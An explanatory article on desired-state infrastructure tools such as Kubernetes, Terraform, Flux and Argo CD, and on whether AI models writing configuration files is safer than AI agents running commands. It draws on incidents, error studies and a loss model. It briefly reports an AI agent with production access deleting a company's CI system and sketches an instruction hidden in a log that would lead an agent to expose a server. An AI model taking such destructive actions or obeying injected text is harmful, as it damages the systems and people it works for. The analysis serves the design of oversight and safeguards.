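# AI-Written Configuration: Whether Risk Moves from Execution to the Specification

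## How desired-state systems work and where an AI model can sit in them

People run a desired-state system by describing in files the condition it should be in. Software then changes the machines until they match the description. Many companies manage their cloud services this way. These are the websites, payment systems and databases they run on rented computers (servers) in someone else's data center. In the older method, which is still common, an engineer logs in and gives the machines one command at a time, such as to start a program, open a connection or delete a disk.

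Companies now hand some of this work to AI models. One proposed safeguard is to let a model write the description of the desired state but never command the machines directly. How much safer this is depends on what the software does with the description, as a small example shows.

Suppose a shop has a payment service, a program that charges customers' cards. One copy of the program could do the job, but computers fail, so the shop runs three. The service keeps its records in a database, and nothing else should be able to connect to that database. The shop's engineers keep both requirements in a folder of text files, shown here without the lines that don't matter:

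```
# payments.yaml
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: payments
spec:
  replicas: 3

# database-access.yaml
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: database-access
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: payments-db
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: payments
```

The first file sets the number of copies ("replicas") at three. The second lets the database accept incoming connections ("ingress") only from programs labeled "payments". Together the files are the specification, and the condition they describe is the desired state. The actual state is whatever is running at the moment, which is normally three copies, but two just after a machine has failed. The second file is also an access policy, a specification of who may do what to which resource.

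### The reconciliation loop

These files use the format of Kubernetes, an open-source system, originally from Google, that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Its maintainers call each Kubernetes object a "record of intent". Almost every object has two parts. A person fills in the "spec" with the desired state, and Kubernetes fills in the "status" with what it finds on the machines.

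A reconciler is software that compares the desired state with the actual state and acts to remove the difference. Kubernetes has many small reconcilers, which it calls controllers, each responsible for one aspect of the cluster. The Kubernetes *Controllers* page compares them to a thermostat. Someone sets a temperature, and the device measures the room and turns the heating on or off to bring the room closer to that temperature.

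When a machine fails and takes a copy of the payment service with it, the controller reads the specification, which calls for three copies, compares it with the actual state, finds two, and requests one more. It usually doesn't start the copy itself. It sends the request to the API server, the central point through which changes to the cluster pass, and other components pick a machine and start the program there. On the next pass of the loop, the controller finds that the actual state matches the specification and does nothing. The loop never ends, and Kubernetes is designed to tolerate a busy cluster that may never settle because something is always changing while the controllers correct it.

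The controller made that repair without an order from anyone, and it did not need information about why a copy was missing. After a crash, a power cut or a colleague's careless deletion, it detects only that there are two copies where there should be three. It also has no information about why the number should be three.

### Terraform and the plan

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, also works from a written desired state, but it runs only when someone invokes it. Engineers mostly use it to manage the underlying machines, networks, storage and permissions that they rent from a cloud provider. It has 62% of the market for such tools, according to *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025).

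An engineer edits the files and asks for a plan, a preview of the changes the tool would make. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* page, Terraform reads the current state of existing objects, compares it with the files, and lists the actions that would make the two agree. The plan alone changes nothing. A second command, apply, carries out the actions, but by default it first draws up a new plan and waits for a person to approve it. Terraform then stops, so if a machine disappears an hour later, Terraform won't replace it until somebody runs the tool again.

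Terraform also depends on a state file, its own record of what it manages. Yang and colleagues distinguish this file from the configuration files and from the cloud itself, which has no central inventory, so one must already know that a machine exists to query it. Terraform can therefore detect that someone has altered a machine it manages, but it cannot discover a new machine that someone created outside Terraform.

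The plan helps a reviewer because it lists what an edit to a text file would change in the system. (Kubernetes has a similar "diff" command, which previews the effect of a set of files.) But a plan can go stale. HashiCorp warns that other changes to the system in the meantime may alter the final effect, and tells teams to check the last plan again before applying it. The reviewer also still has to judge whether the listed changes are a good idea.

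### Infrastructure as code, GitOps, drift and pruning

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks and permissions in files that a tool applies. The idea dates from the 1990s. It appeals to engineers because they can treat infrastructure the way programmers treat software. They keep the files under version control, which preserves every earlier version, and propose each change as a pull request, which colleagues review before anyone merges it.

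GitOps goes further by having a reconciler automatically follow the repository, which is usually kept in the version-control system Git. OpenGitOps, a standards project whose founding members include Amazon, GitHub and Red Hat, gives it four principles: people declare the desired state, they store it with its full history, software pulls it from there automatically, and software continuously works to apply it. Merging a change therefore deploys it without further human action.

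Flux is one such reconciler. In the example on Flux's *Kustomization* page, it fetches the repository every five minutes, validates the files against the cluster, and applies them. Every ten minutes it also compares the cluster with the files and corrects any differences in the cluster.

A desired-state system corrects drift, the gap between the files and the live system that appears when someone changes the system directly. In interviews at a large cloud provider, Yang and colleagues heard that engineers bypassed the files to fix outages quickly, to try out performance settings without writing code for every trial, and to switch on extra logging while debugging. If nobody copies an emergency fix back into the files, the next Terraform run undoes it, because Terraform changes the live system to match the files.

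Reconcilers differ in how strictly they enforce the files. Argo CD, another widely used GitOps tool, checks for differences every three minutes by default. But according to its *Automated Sync Policy* page, it reverts manual changes only if an administrator turns that behavior on, and then responds after five seconds.

Pruning means that the reconciler deletes anything the specification no longer lists. This removes services from the machines once engineers have removed them from the files, but it also means that the reconciler treats any omission as an instruction to delete. HashiCorp's *Destroy a resource* page explains that deleting a resource's entry from the Terraform files and applying them destroys the real resource. Flux requires whoever sets it up to choose whether to enable pruning. Argo CD leaves pruning off by default as a safety measure, and even with pruning on, it guards against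 deleting all of an application's resources when the repository lists none.

Deleting a file that looks unused can remove a restriction on access. Suppose someone deletes database-access.yaml because no program seems to use it. With pruning on, Flux then deletes the access policy from the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies* page, a program accepts all inbound connections unless a policy selects it. If the shop has no other policy covering the database, anything that can reach the database over the network can now connect to it.

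### Three edits to the payment service

Before a holiday sale, an engineer changes "replicas: 3" to "replicas: 5". The edit is valid and is what the shop wants. A colleague approves it, and the reconciler finds three copies where there should be five and starts two more.

Now suppose the engineer mistypes the line as "replcas: 5". Kubernetes can check incoming files for unrecognized or duplicate fields. In the strict setting, the default for its command-line tool, it rejects any file that contains them. Looser settings only warn or skip the check. This is a simple static check, an automatic test of a specification made without running it. The edit fails at once, and the three copies keep running.

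The third edit comes from an AI model told to cut costs. The model looks at the traffic, calculates that one copy can handle it on an ordinary day, and writes "replicas: 1". One is a valid number, so the file passes the check that caught the typing slip. The reconciler stops two copies and then correctly finds that the actual state matches the desired state. Costs fall, and customers notice nothing until the remaining copy crashes. The controller then starts a replacement, as designed, but nobody can pay until it is running.

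That is an intent error, which means the specification is valid and applies cleanly but does not do what people wanted. The shop wanted to save money and still take payments during a crash, but the model received only the goal of saving money. The old file contained the number three but didn't record that its purpose was to keep payments working during a crash.

The loop that protected the shop now undoes quick repairs. If an engineer types a command to bring back the other two copies, Flux, on the schedule in its example, will return the count to one within about ten minutes. To make the repair last, the engineer has to change the file.

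Some of Kubernetes' own safeguards don't apply here either. When engineers release a new version of a program, Kubernetes replaces the copies gradually, keeping at least 75% of them up by default, and saves a revision they can return to. But Kubernetes' *Deployments* page says that changing the number of copies triggers no such rollout and creates no revision. Rolling back would restore an older version of the program and leave the count at one. The most recent number that people believe worked is in the repository's history.

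An intent error can be as small as a hyphen. Suppose the engineers tighten the database's policy so that it admits only the payment program, and only from the part of the cluster (the "namespace") that belongs to the shop team:

```
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {team: shop}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: payments}
```

As written, a program must meet both conditions. Adding a hyphen before "podSelector" turns them into two separate list entries, and a program then needs to match only one. Both versions are valid, but the second lets the database accept connections from every program in the shop team's namespace and from any program labeled "payments" in the database's own namespace. The Kubernetes documentation warns about this mistake and recommends a command that shows how the system has interpreted the policy.

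### Two places for a model

Every change to such a system travels the same path:

```
a person's intent → specification → checks → reconciler → actual state
```

The reconciler continuously compares the specification with the actual state. Earlier checks compare the specification with rules that someone has written down. A rule that payments must never drop below two copies, for example, would have stopped the third edit. No software can compare the specification with the intent, because the intent is in someone's head, though a colleague who reads the pull request might know it.

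A model can enter this path at two points. The first is execution, where it acts directly on the running system through commands or a programming interface. In *Agentic AI is reintroducing ClickOps*, Dortort describes an agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) that detects high processor use and issues a command to increase a service to five copies. The command changes the live system but not the repository, which creates drift. Such commands are appealing because they are quick, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, they bypass change review, leave no audit trail, and leave the live system as the only record of the result.

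They can also go badly wrong in minutes. In HelixML's *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026), an employee describes giving a coding agent direct access to the production cluster while waiting for a flight to take off. By the time the plane reached 10,000 feet, the agent had deleted the system that builds and tests the company's software. Agents at HelixML now open pull requests instead.

The second point of entry is specification authoring, in which the model writes or edits the files and leaves the action to the reconciler. The technology outlet TFiR describes the simplest version, in which AI edits the files in Git and Argo CD brings the cluster into line. Crossplane, an open-source project for managing infrastructure through a single interface, argues that this approach suits agents because desired state, actual state and policy are all available in one place. Dortort wants the agent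 to propose a change, a human to review it, and the usual pipeline to apply it. He would let the agent act directly only in emergencies, such as a cascading failure at night, and only for steps that someone can reverse.

An AI model can have a wider or narrower role in writing configuration. When infrastructure drifts from its Terraform files, Yang and colleagues' system, NSync, reads the cloud provider's log of changes, uses a language model to infer what the engineer was trying to do, and edits the files to match. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) describes a narrower role, in which the model never edits the file. The model outputs an object, a field and a new value. Ordinary code then finds the exact characters to replace and changes only those, or makes no change if the target is missing or ambiguous. A human merges the result. This prevents clumsy edits, such as a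 dropped line or a change in the wrong place. Davineni relies on the human reviewer to judge whether the change is right, since the code would also accurately apply a mistaken request, such as one to set the payment service to one copy.

The line between the two positions also depends on permissions. With Argo CD, a deployment pipeline can deploy by committing to the repository and no longer needs access to the Argo CD server, which the project presents as a benefit. A model that may merge its own changes into a repository that a reconciler follows can likewise change production within a few minutes, even without formal access to the cluster. The only separation between that model and execution is whatever checks and reviewers its changes must pass first.

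Advocates of having AI models write configuration files instead of running commands expect fewer failures, because the model cannot improvise on a live system. But the model may put errors in the files, which the reconciler will then apply as written. The question is how much of the risk disappears and how much moves from execution to the specification. Managing the risk that moves depends on whether static checks, review and staged rollout (trying a change on a small part of the system first) can keep up when AI writes the files.

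## What writing specifications removes from the risk and what it leaves

Some engineers would let a model write specifications but not run commands, mainly because the repository records every change, people can preview and review a change before it takes effect, deterministic software applies it, and the team can revert it. Dortort makes this argument at the greatest length. Red Hat and HelixML agree, but both have a financial interest, since Red Hat sells a commercial version of Kubernetes and HelixML sells the agent product it recommends.

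### The case for authoring

When an agent enlarges a service by direct command, the only record is what it logs, which may be one sentence about high processor use. Dortort argues that a team can rebuild a system only from a specification, which describes what should exist, because even a complete log of commands records only what happened. After the agent deleted the build system, HelixML's employee had no commit to revert and spent half the flight rebuilding it while colleagues sent passwords and keys over WhatsApp.

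Red Hat adds that regulations in some industries require a company to show who started a change, whether that person had the right to make it, and whether someone approved it before it went live. A reviewed pull request holds most of that evidence. Dortort points out that when an agent acts directly, it isn't clear whether prompting the agent counts as approving what it did.

Reviewers also need something definite to check. Given the same files, state and data from the cloud provider, Terraform produces the same plan every time, so the reviewer sees the change itself rather than the model's account of it. HelixML describes the arrangement working well. After a 4 a.m. alert that the build system's disk had 8.5% of its space left, the agent opened a pull request that changed one line, raising the disk size from 8 to 20 gigabytes. It warned that the installation tool might not pass the new size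 on to the disk. A person merged the pull request, and the disk grew without downtime.

The employee says such a review takes ten seconds, and plans to let disk enlargements merge automatically once the agent has handled 50 of them correctly. Those changes would then merge without human review. HelixML answers that the agent would still be unable to run commands, and that the automatic rule would cover only one field.

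Keeping the model away from the live system also has a security benefit. An attacker who can write to a log can hide an instruction there, such as one to open a server to the whole internet. An agent with direct access might act on it immediately, whereas one that can only propose changes would put the change in a pull request, where a reviewer could notice it.

HelixML goes too far in claiming that the credential that lets an agent resize a disk also lets it delete everything else, because Kubernetes can grant permission to change an object without permission to delete it. A narrower credential might have saved the build system without any move to GitOps. Dortort replies that narrow permissions are hard to design for agents because nobody can predict which actions an agent will take.

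The third reason, deterministic application, matters most when one change needs several steps. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, asked four agents to turn an ordinary rented machine into a "spot" machine, a cheaper kind that the provider can take back. This meant saving the machine's disk image, destroying the machine and creating a new one. The agents that used the command line, program code or the provider's website failed while saving the image. The Terraform agent did better because it had to change only one attribute in a file, and Terraform worked out the remaining steps.

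However, the determinism begins only after the model has written the file. Davineni asked a frontier model to make 83 small edits, five times each, by rewriting the whole file. The model got 97.6% of the runs right, but for six of the edits, the same request succeeded on some runs and damaged the file on others. Davineni recommends letting ordinary code make the edit, which removes this variation, but the model still chooses the value.

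Reverting a bad change can restore production quickly. Blended Labs' *How I took down prod* reports that after an AI agent's commit deleted a cluster's root configuration in June 2026, the engineer in charge had production back about 11 minutes after noticing, and it credits GitOps for the speed. This gives some support to Red Hat's promise that one command restores the last known good version with "no guesswork", but not to its promise of "no downtime". A revert also restores only the description of the system. If the wrong change destroyed a machine, the reconciler will build a new one from the old file, without the data that was on the old disk.

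Recovering data takes separate preparation. When CERN, the physics laboratory, lost part of its web hosting, engineers restored the Kubernetes files from a backup and re-attached the storage volumes, according to slides published by USENIX. This was possible because a setting kept volumes after deletion. The laboratory's home page came back about five and a half hours after the engineers switched off the reconcilers.

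### The relocation argument

*AI + GitOps*, by VK, gives an example of the opposing view. An AI tool suggested raising a payment service's maximum number of copies from 10 to 30, and the processor time reserved for each copy from 0.2 to 0.5 of a core, to improve performance under load. The team merged the change, the pipeline applied it, and every check passed.

A few hours later the cluster was adding machines aggressively, costs were rising, and unrelated programs were intermittently short of processor time. At full size the service could now reserve 15 cores, up from two. The tool had no information that speed wasn't critical for this service or that other teams shared the cluster. VK concludes that GitOps guarantees a system will match its description, but not that the description is right.

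An advocate of authoring can fairly reply that a model with direct access would have made the same misjudgment, and the team would then have had no diff to examine afterwards. VK's case shows only that authoring doesn't prevent errors of judgment. The relocation argument has three further parts that try to show authoring makes things worse, all concerning how a reconciler could compound an error once it is in the file.

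A reconciler may undo repairs, as Flux would if the shop's engineers restored their missing copies by hand. A manual fix usually lasts when no reconciler is running. Argo CD also can't roll back an application while automated sync is on, according to its documentation. Engineers at Adevinta, an online classifieds company, caught an unwanted deletion halfway through and had to shut down Argo CD's controller to keep the deletion from spreading to other clusters.

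The reconciler also undoes harmful manual changes on ordinary days, and the team can pause it or revert the file when it restores a wrong value. But to do so, the people on call need to know where the wrong value comes from. Someone who doesn't may repair the same thing several times before looking in the repository.

A reconciler can also spread an error widely. In August 2021 an engineer at the travel site Skyscanner removed the marks around a template in a file that supplied configuration to every region, an edit that people there described as having no effect. The resulting configuration contained no valid services, the company's system sent it to every region at once, and Argo CD deleted 478 services, according to iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*.

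Red Hat lists the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 among outages that better control of human error might prevent, but in that failure an automated update sent one defective configuration file to millions of Windows machines. Advocates can reply that a company chooses how widely to apply a change and can start with a small part of the system. Starting small is slower, though, and Skyscanner's file was useful precisely because it reached every region immediately.

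The Skyscanner case also shows that with pruning on, a missing file is enough to delete a running service, whereas people rarely delete one by forgetting to type a command. At Ory, which makes login software, an automated process removed three files from the repository, and the reconciler treated all the programs they covered as ones to delete.

The defenders' technical remedy is a guard against total deletion. iximiuz Labs recommends that the reconciler refuse to act on an empty result, and Argo CD has a similar default guard against emptying an application. These guards don't help when the files list only eleven of twelve services, because the omission looks exactly like a decision to retire one. The person who explained the outage in Ory's chat called this the bane of GitOps, then added, "Still better than manually running shell scripts".

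### A simple model of expected loss

Both sides can be right about individual cases, because they are mostly talking about different quantities. A simple model separates them:

```
expected loss = N × p × (1 − d) × L + E
```

N is the number of changes per period, and p is the chance that a change is wrong. d is the share of wrong changes caught in time, so 1 − d is the share that gets through. L is the mean loss per wrong change that gets through. E covers losses from faults in the reconciler, which occur even when the specification is right.

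If a hypothetical company makes 100 changes a month and p is 5%, five of them are wrong. If checks and reviewers catch 90% of the wrong changes, 0.5 faults escape each month, or one every two months. If AI then writes the files and the company makes 1,000 changes a month at the same p, 50 are wrong, and catching 90% of them lets five through. To keep the number at 0.5, d, the share caught, must rise to 99%. The company could get the same result by cutting p to 0.5%, or keep the total loss steady by limiting each escaped fault to a tenth of the damage.

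Adding invented prices shows why the comparison with direct execution can mislead. Suppose the company's agent first runs commands directly, making 100 changes a month. The company catches half of the wrong ones and loses $20,000 on each of the others, for a total of $50,000 a month. With authoring it catches 90%, but each escaped fault costs $60,000 because the reconciler applies it widely, and faults in the reconciler add a fixed $5,000 a month. The total falls to $35,000, so authoring is the better choice. At 1,000 changes a month, authoring costs $305,000 and direct commands would cost $500,000. Authoring is still safer for any given change, but the company loses about six times as much as it did when its agent ran 100 commands a month.

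Authoring most clearly improves d, because the preview, checks and review all happen before the live system changes. L could rise or fall, since a revert shortens many outages, but wide application, pruning and undone repairs make some faults more damaging. N will probably rise, because a model can propose changes with little effort and a company that trusts its safeguards has less reason to limit them. More changes may also bring more benefits, which the formula leaves out.

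It's less clear what happens to p. In the experiment by Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, the Terraform agent and the command-line agent both created new machines successfully every time. On updates to existing machines, the Terraform agent succeeded 33% of the time and the command-line agent 67%. The researchers blamed the model's input limit, which was too small to fit Terraform's full record of existing resources, and expected larger limits to help. They tested only three kinds of update, with an assistant built on GPT-4, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but they do show that writing a correct specification can require more information about the system than issuing a single command does.

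E is easy to forget because it is zero when nothing reconciles. Part of it comes from ordinary bugs, and part arises when two workflows each apply a valid specification to shared resources. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, point out that a tool such as Terraform accounts for conflicts only within its own workflow, and even there not completely. In their example, one agent is trying to remove a machine permanently, while another is trying to destroy and replace it. If the second agent goes first, the first agent's request fails, and the first agent keeps retrying until it has destroyed the replacement.

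Neither request was faulty by itself, and reviewing them separately would not have exposed the problem. Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, a system that would hold back conflicting operations before they reach the cloud provider, so they have an interest in showing that the gap exists. If agents share a repository, their changes might at least conflict in the files before the requests reach the provider, which can't happen when they work from separate repositories.

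The formula gives an average, and one outage like Skyscanner's can outweigh years of small faults. It also treats its terms as independent, although they affect one another. A tenfold rise in N may lower d if the same reviewers have to read everything. When one model writes all the files, it may repeat a single misunderstanding in many places, so that related faults escape together.

### A precedent in formally verified software

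Formal verification is an earlier attempt to remove a large class of errors by relying on a specification. Programmers prove mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets its specification. A reconciler similarly keeps a live system consistent with its files, but less rigorously. If such guarantees move errors elsewhere, the bugs that remain in verified programs should show where.

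Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several servers, and together they have about 108,000 lines of code. The researchers read the code and specifications and tested the programs with duplicated network messages, interrupted disk writes and spurious operating system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they reported their findings to the developers.

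They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, the mostly unproven code that connects the proven part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of these could make a server crash or hang. In one case Verdi erased its old saved copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at that moment lost the data. Three bugs were in the verification tools. When the program that searches for proofs crashed, IronFleet's build tool would accept any program, because it read the first line of output, which reported no errors, and stopped before the line that reported the crash.

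Only two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivered it twice. The program did so anyway. The researchers disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug, saying they had known about the gap and that their definition of consistency did not include the requirement. The other bug was in a Chapar example program, where a check could never fail because it tested a condition the program had just established.

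The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which servers agree on what has happened. Bug reports from four widely used unverified systems listed 12 protocol bugs in a single year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were mature products with far more features. In a mailing-list discussion, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) argued that the useful comparison is with systems that people checked by other methods for the same money. Similarly, HelixML compares authoring with careless direct access, but a fairer comparison would be with direct access on which a company had spent as much effort, with narrow permissions, backups and an approval step.

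The study covers three systems and 16 bugs, too few to establish much about proportions, and it supports only part of the relocation argument. The proofs seem to have removed the errors they covered rather than just moving them, and most of the remaining bugs were in the connecting code. In a cloud system, the nearest equivalent is the boundary between the reconciler and the provider, which belongs under E. Neither of the specification bugs made the existing servers return wrong results, but they meant that verification could miss a later mistake.

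Specification errors did so little harm in Fonseca and colleagues' sample for a reason that doesn't carry over to the cloud. A verified program is written separately from its specification, so the two can be checked against each other. As Fonseca and colleagues explain, a proven component can fail only if the developers make a mistake in the program and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. A reconciler builds the system from the specification, with no separately written program to check it against, so a single mistake in the specification can cause a failure. By this reasoning, wrong specifications should cause a larger share of the problems in desired-state systems than they did in Fonseca's sample.

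Recent work in which AI writes or tests verified code fits the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an automated attack on a verified version of zlib, a common compression program. According to a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code. The attack did find two bugs outside the proofs, one in the underlying software that runs the program and the other a missing specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a paper on security software written by AI agents, reports that a routine for encoding messages passed all its proofs but was wrong for every security setting above the smallest. Tests with known answers exposed the error.

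*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how well a model writes specifications. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, 500 real software problems. It solved 95% of them when given a correct formal specification and 85% without one. When it had to write the specification itself, the gain disappeared. Only 56% of its specifications passed the researchers' audit, and the rest usually failed because they left out part of the required behavior. These specifications were for program code, so the rate may be different for cloud configuration.

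*After Cheap Discovery* (2026), an article about software security, partly defends specifications because writing one requires the writer to state which parts of a system should trust each other, earlier than they would otherwise have to. But if the writer draws that line in the wrong place, a proof will confirm the mistake. The article also warns that an organization under pressure to release may weaken a specification until its program passes, which is hard to detect because it looks like engineering judgment. It recommends reviewing changes to a specification as strictly as changes to the code.

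## What studies of configuration errors found before AI wrote the files

For more than twenty years, researchers have studied the mistakes people make in configuration files. Their counts of these mistakes bear on d in the loss formula, the share of wrong changes caught in time. In the shop's files, a static check catches the misspelled "replcas: 5" but accepts the wrong value in "replicas: 1". If models make errors similar to people's, then the more of those errors resemble the misspelling, the more of them automatic checks could catch.

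The older studies predate Kubernetes, so their percentages describe the servers and habits of their time.

### Errors that spare machines don't hide

*Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) studied three large services under confidentiality agreements. One was a portal with email and newsgroups, another hosted content for customers around the world, and people used the third mostly for reading. The records covered between three months and a year per service and included 138 failures that users could have noticed. Two services gave the researchers access to their problem databases, and the third supplied the reports its staff wrote after major failures. The database fields for cause and time often contradicted the staff's written accounts, so the researchers relied on the written accounts.

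Mistakes by operators, the staff who ran the systems, were the leading cause of failures at two of the three services. At all three, more than half of the operator mistakes that led to failures were configuration errors, and at one nearly all were. Most happened during ordinary work such as adding hardware or upgrading software, and only a few while someone was fixing another problem.

Hardware and software failed more often than operators made mistakes, but the services kept spare machines that took over when another machine failed. An operator's mistake was usually in a file that all or much of the service used, including the spare machines. A reconciler that applies one file everywhere has the same weakness.

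At the third service, by contrast, network problems caused 76% of failures. Oppenheimer and colleagues attribute this to its simpler software, its spare machines and the small number of day-to-day changes its staff made (a low N in the loss formula).

One of the portal's failures was an intent error. An operator set up a mail server without the program that looks up usernames. The server allowed this, but it also needed the program to check whether people posting to the newsgroups were real users. Without it, the server silently discarded their messages.

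The researchers examined which remedies would have helped with 40 of the portal's failures. Testing the live service with realistic requests, such as posting a message and checking that it appeared, would have prevented or reduced 26 of them. The researchers also wanted a checker for configuration files, and a way for operators to describe their intent at a high level so that software could compare the files with it. They also suggested generating the detailed files from the high-level description, which is closer to what desired-state tools do but leaves no separately written files to compare with the description.

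Three services are a small sample. The researchers also excluded security incidents because the services recorded them inconsistently, so their figures would not include an access policy that let an intruder in.

### Settings that break a rule and settings that don't

Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*, came closest to measuring how many errors a program could recognize. They examined 546 errors that users had reported, 309 of them from a commercial storage system with thousands of customers. The rest came from four open-source products: the CentOS operating system, the MySQL database, the Apache web server and OpenLDAP, which stores directories of users.

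Depending on the product, 70.0% to 85.5% of the errors were wrong values for a setting. The others involved incompatible software versions, or components that someone had installed or arranged wrongly. The researchers divided the wrong values into illegal ones, which clearly break a rule about format or content, and legal ones, which the software accepts although they don't do what the user needs. Illegal values made up 38.1% to 53.7% of the wrong values.

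Multiplying these percentages by the number of errors from each product gives a rough total for the whole sample:

```
illegal values                     about 220    40%
legal but wrong values             about 214    39%
versions, components and others    about 112    21%
total                                    546   100%
```

Illegal values made up the smallest share of errors in CentOS, at about 27%, and the largest in the commercial system, at about 43%. A perfect checker for illegal values would therefore have caught about two errors in five, far fewer than the 90% caught by checks and reviewers together in the earlier company example. Automated checks could catch more than this, since a program with a list of compatible versions could also find some errors in the last group.

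Many illegal values are also harder to spot than a misspelling. In one example from Yin and colleagues, a website's PHP software could keep up to 400 database connections open, but its MySQL database allowed only 300. Either number is fine alone, so a checker that reads one file at a time will accept both. Conflicts between values accounted for 12.2% to 29.7% of the wrong settings. Between 21.7% and 57.3% of all the errors involved configuration outside the product in question, some of it on other machines. A shared repository could help if the team keeps both conflicting settings in it, because a checker can then read them together.

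The products identified the faulty setting in only 7% to 16% of cases, depending on the product, and failed without any message in roughly a quarter of cases.

People fix many typing errors themselves and never report them, so the true share of illegal values was probably higher than the sample shows. But nobody reports a wrong legal value that has done no visible harm yet, such as the shop's single copy before its first crash, and counting those errors would lower the share. On every product, more than half of the errors came up the first time someone used the product or one of its features. Teams with a repository spend much of their time editing configurations that already work, and those edits may go wrong in other ways.

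### Rules that nobody has written down

A checker can enforce only the rules it has, and in many products the rules exist only in the program's code. *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes SPEX, a tool that extracts these rules by following each setting through the source code. It records limits such as a number's allowed range or a requirement that one setting be larger than another. SPEX inferred about 3,800 rules for more than 2,500 settings in a commercial storage system and six open-source servers.

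SPEX then tested the programs by breaking the rules. It found 743 cases in which a program crashed, hung, failed silently or misbehaved in some other way. By the time of publication, developers had confirmed or fixed 364 of these.

One case involved OpenLDAP, whose code limits the number of "listener threads" to 16. The manual does not mention the limit. If someone sets the number to 32, the server crashes after starting and prints only "segmentation fault". This is a generic memory error, so at least two users reported a software bug. When Xu and colleagues reported the problem, the developer refused to change the program or the manual because 32 was not a valid setting.

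A second OpenLDAP setting must be between 4 and 255, and the program silently replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit, so someone who writes 300 gets 255. A reconciler managing that file would find the 300 in place and report that the actual state matched the specification.

SPEX shows that software can discover many rules automatically, which would let a checker reject bad values before they reach a live system. But its 3,800 rules don't show how often people break them, and source code contains no rule about how many copies a particular shop needs. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) returned to the problem of catching errors early.

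### Defects in Kubernetes files

*Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (Zhang, Paul and colleagues, 2025) provides the best baseline for the files that AI models now write. The researchers started with public GitHub projects labelled "Kubernetes". They excluded copies of other projects and kept those with at least ten contributors in which at least a tenth of the files were Kubernetes configuration. That left 185.

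In March 2024 the researchers downloaded all the projects' recorded changes and problem reports, more than half a million items. They searched for words such as "bug", "fix" and "mistake", filtered the results down to about 2,000 items on Kubernetes configuration, and read those by hand. They found 719 defects, counting a problem as a defect only if someone had described the harm it did and someone had repaired it.

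Of these, 161 caused crashes, 194 made Kubernetes carry out an operation incorrectly, and 178 made something unavailable to users. Another 52 caused no obvious symptom. In those cases the cluster kept running but ignored or overrode the settings in the file, and engineers found out only by querying the cluster by hand.

The researchers sorted the defects into 15 categories and ran eight freely available static tools on the files. The last column of the table gives the largest share of known defects that any single tool found.

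| Category | Defects | Typical mistake | Best result of any tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity referencing | 125 | A name or label points to the wrong object or to none | 1% |
| Unsatisfied dependency | 105 | Something the file relies on is missing | No rule |
| Security | 92 | Permissions are too wide or too narrow | 2% for access control, 39% for a program's own privileges |
| Data fields | 87 | Bad syntax, a wrong data type or a name that is too long | 50% for syntax, at most 9% for the rest |
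| Version incompatibility | 58 | The file uses a feature that Kubernetes has dropped | 2% |
| Container provisioning | 52 | Wrong startup arguments or too little memory | 27% for memory and similar limits, no rule for arguments |
| Custom resource | 46 | An add-on type of object has a wrong setting | No rule |
| Conditional | 40 | An if-else test in a template has the wrong logic | No rule |
| Volume mounting | 30 | A program gets the wrong storage | No rule |
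| Probing | 22 | A health check is missing or wrong | 20% |
| Namespaces | 15 | An object is in the wrong part of the cluster | 14% |
| Incorrect Helming | 13 | A template contains a fixed value where the user's own should go | No rule |
| Pod scheduling | 12 | A program runs on an unsuitable machine | Rule exists, no score listed |
| Property annotation | 12 | A note meant for other software is wrong | No rule |
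| Orphanism | 10 | Nothing uses an object, or it refers to a missing account | No rule |

Eight of the 15 categories were covered by rules in at least one tool. Leaving out the subtypes that had no rule, these categories contain 416 defects, or 58% of the total. But even if no two tools found the same defect, the eight tools together found fewer than one in ten of the 719.

A tool can detect that a file sets no memory limit, but it can't check whether a limit is right without information about how the program behaves. In one of the defects, the file set a limit of 256 mebibytes, which is a valid value, but the program needed 550 and hung. Similarly, a tool can flag a policy that grants access to everything, but to evaluate a narrower policy it would need a list of the permissions the program uses.

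A correct file can also become wrong without anyone editing it. Zhang and colleagues trace a five-hour outage at Reddit in March 2023 to a label that a newer version of Kubernetes had made obsolete.

The test put the tools at a disadvantage in two ways. If a project already ran one of them, its developers would have fixed what it found before the mistake was recorded, leaving the defects that tools tend to miss. The researchers also counted an alert as false if it didn't match one of their 719 defects, although some of those alerts may have been real problems that nobody had reported. Yamllint, a format checker, found half of the syntax errors, but only about one in a thousand of its syntax alerts matched a known defect, probably in part because of this counting rule. Even so, a developer who gets a thousand alerts for each confirmed defect will probably stop reading them.

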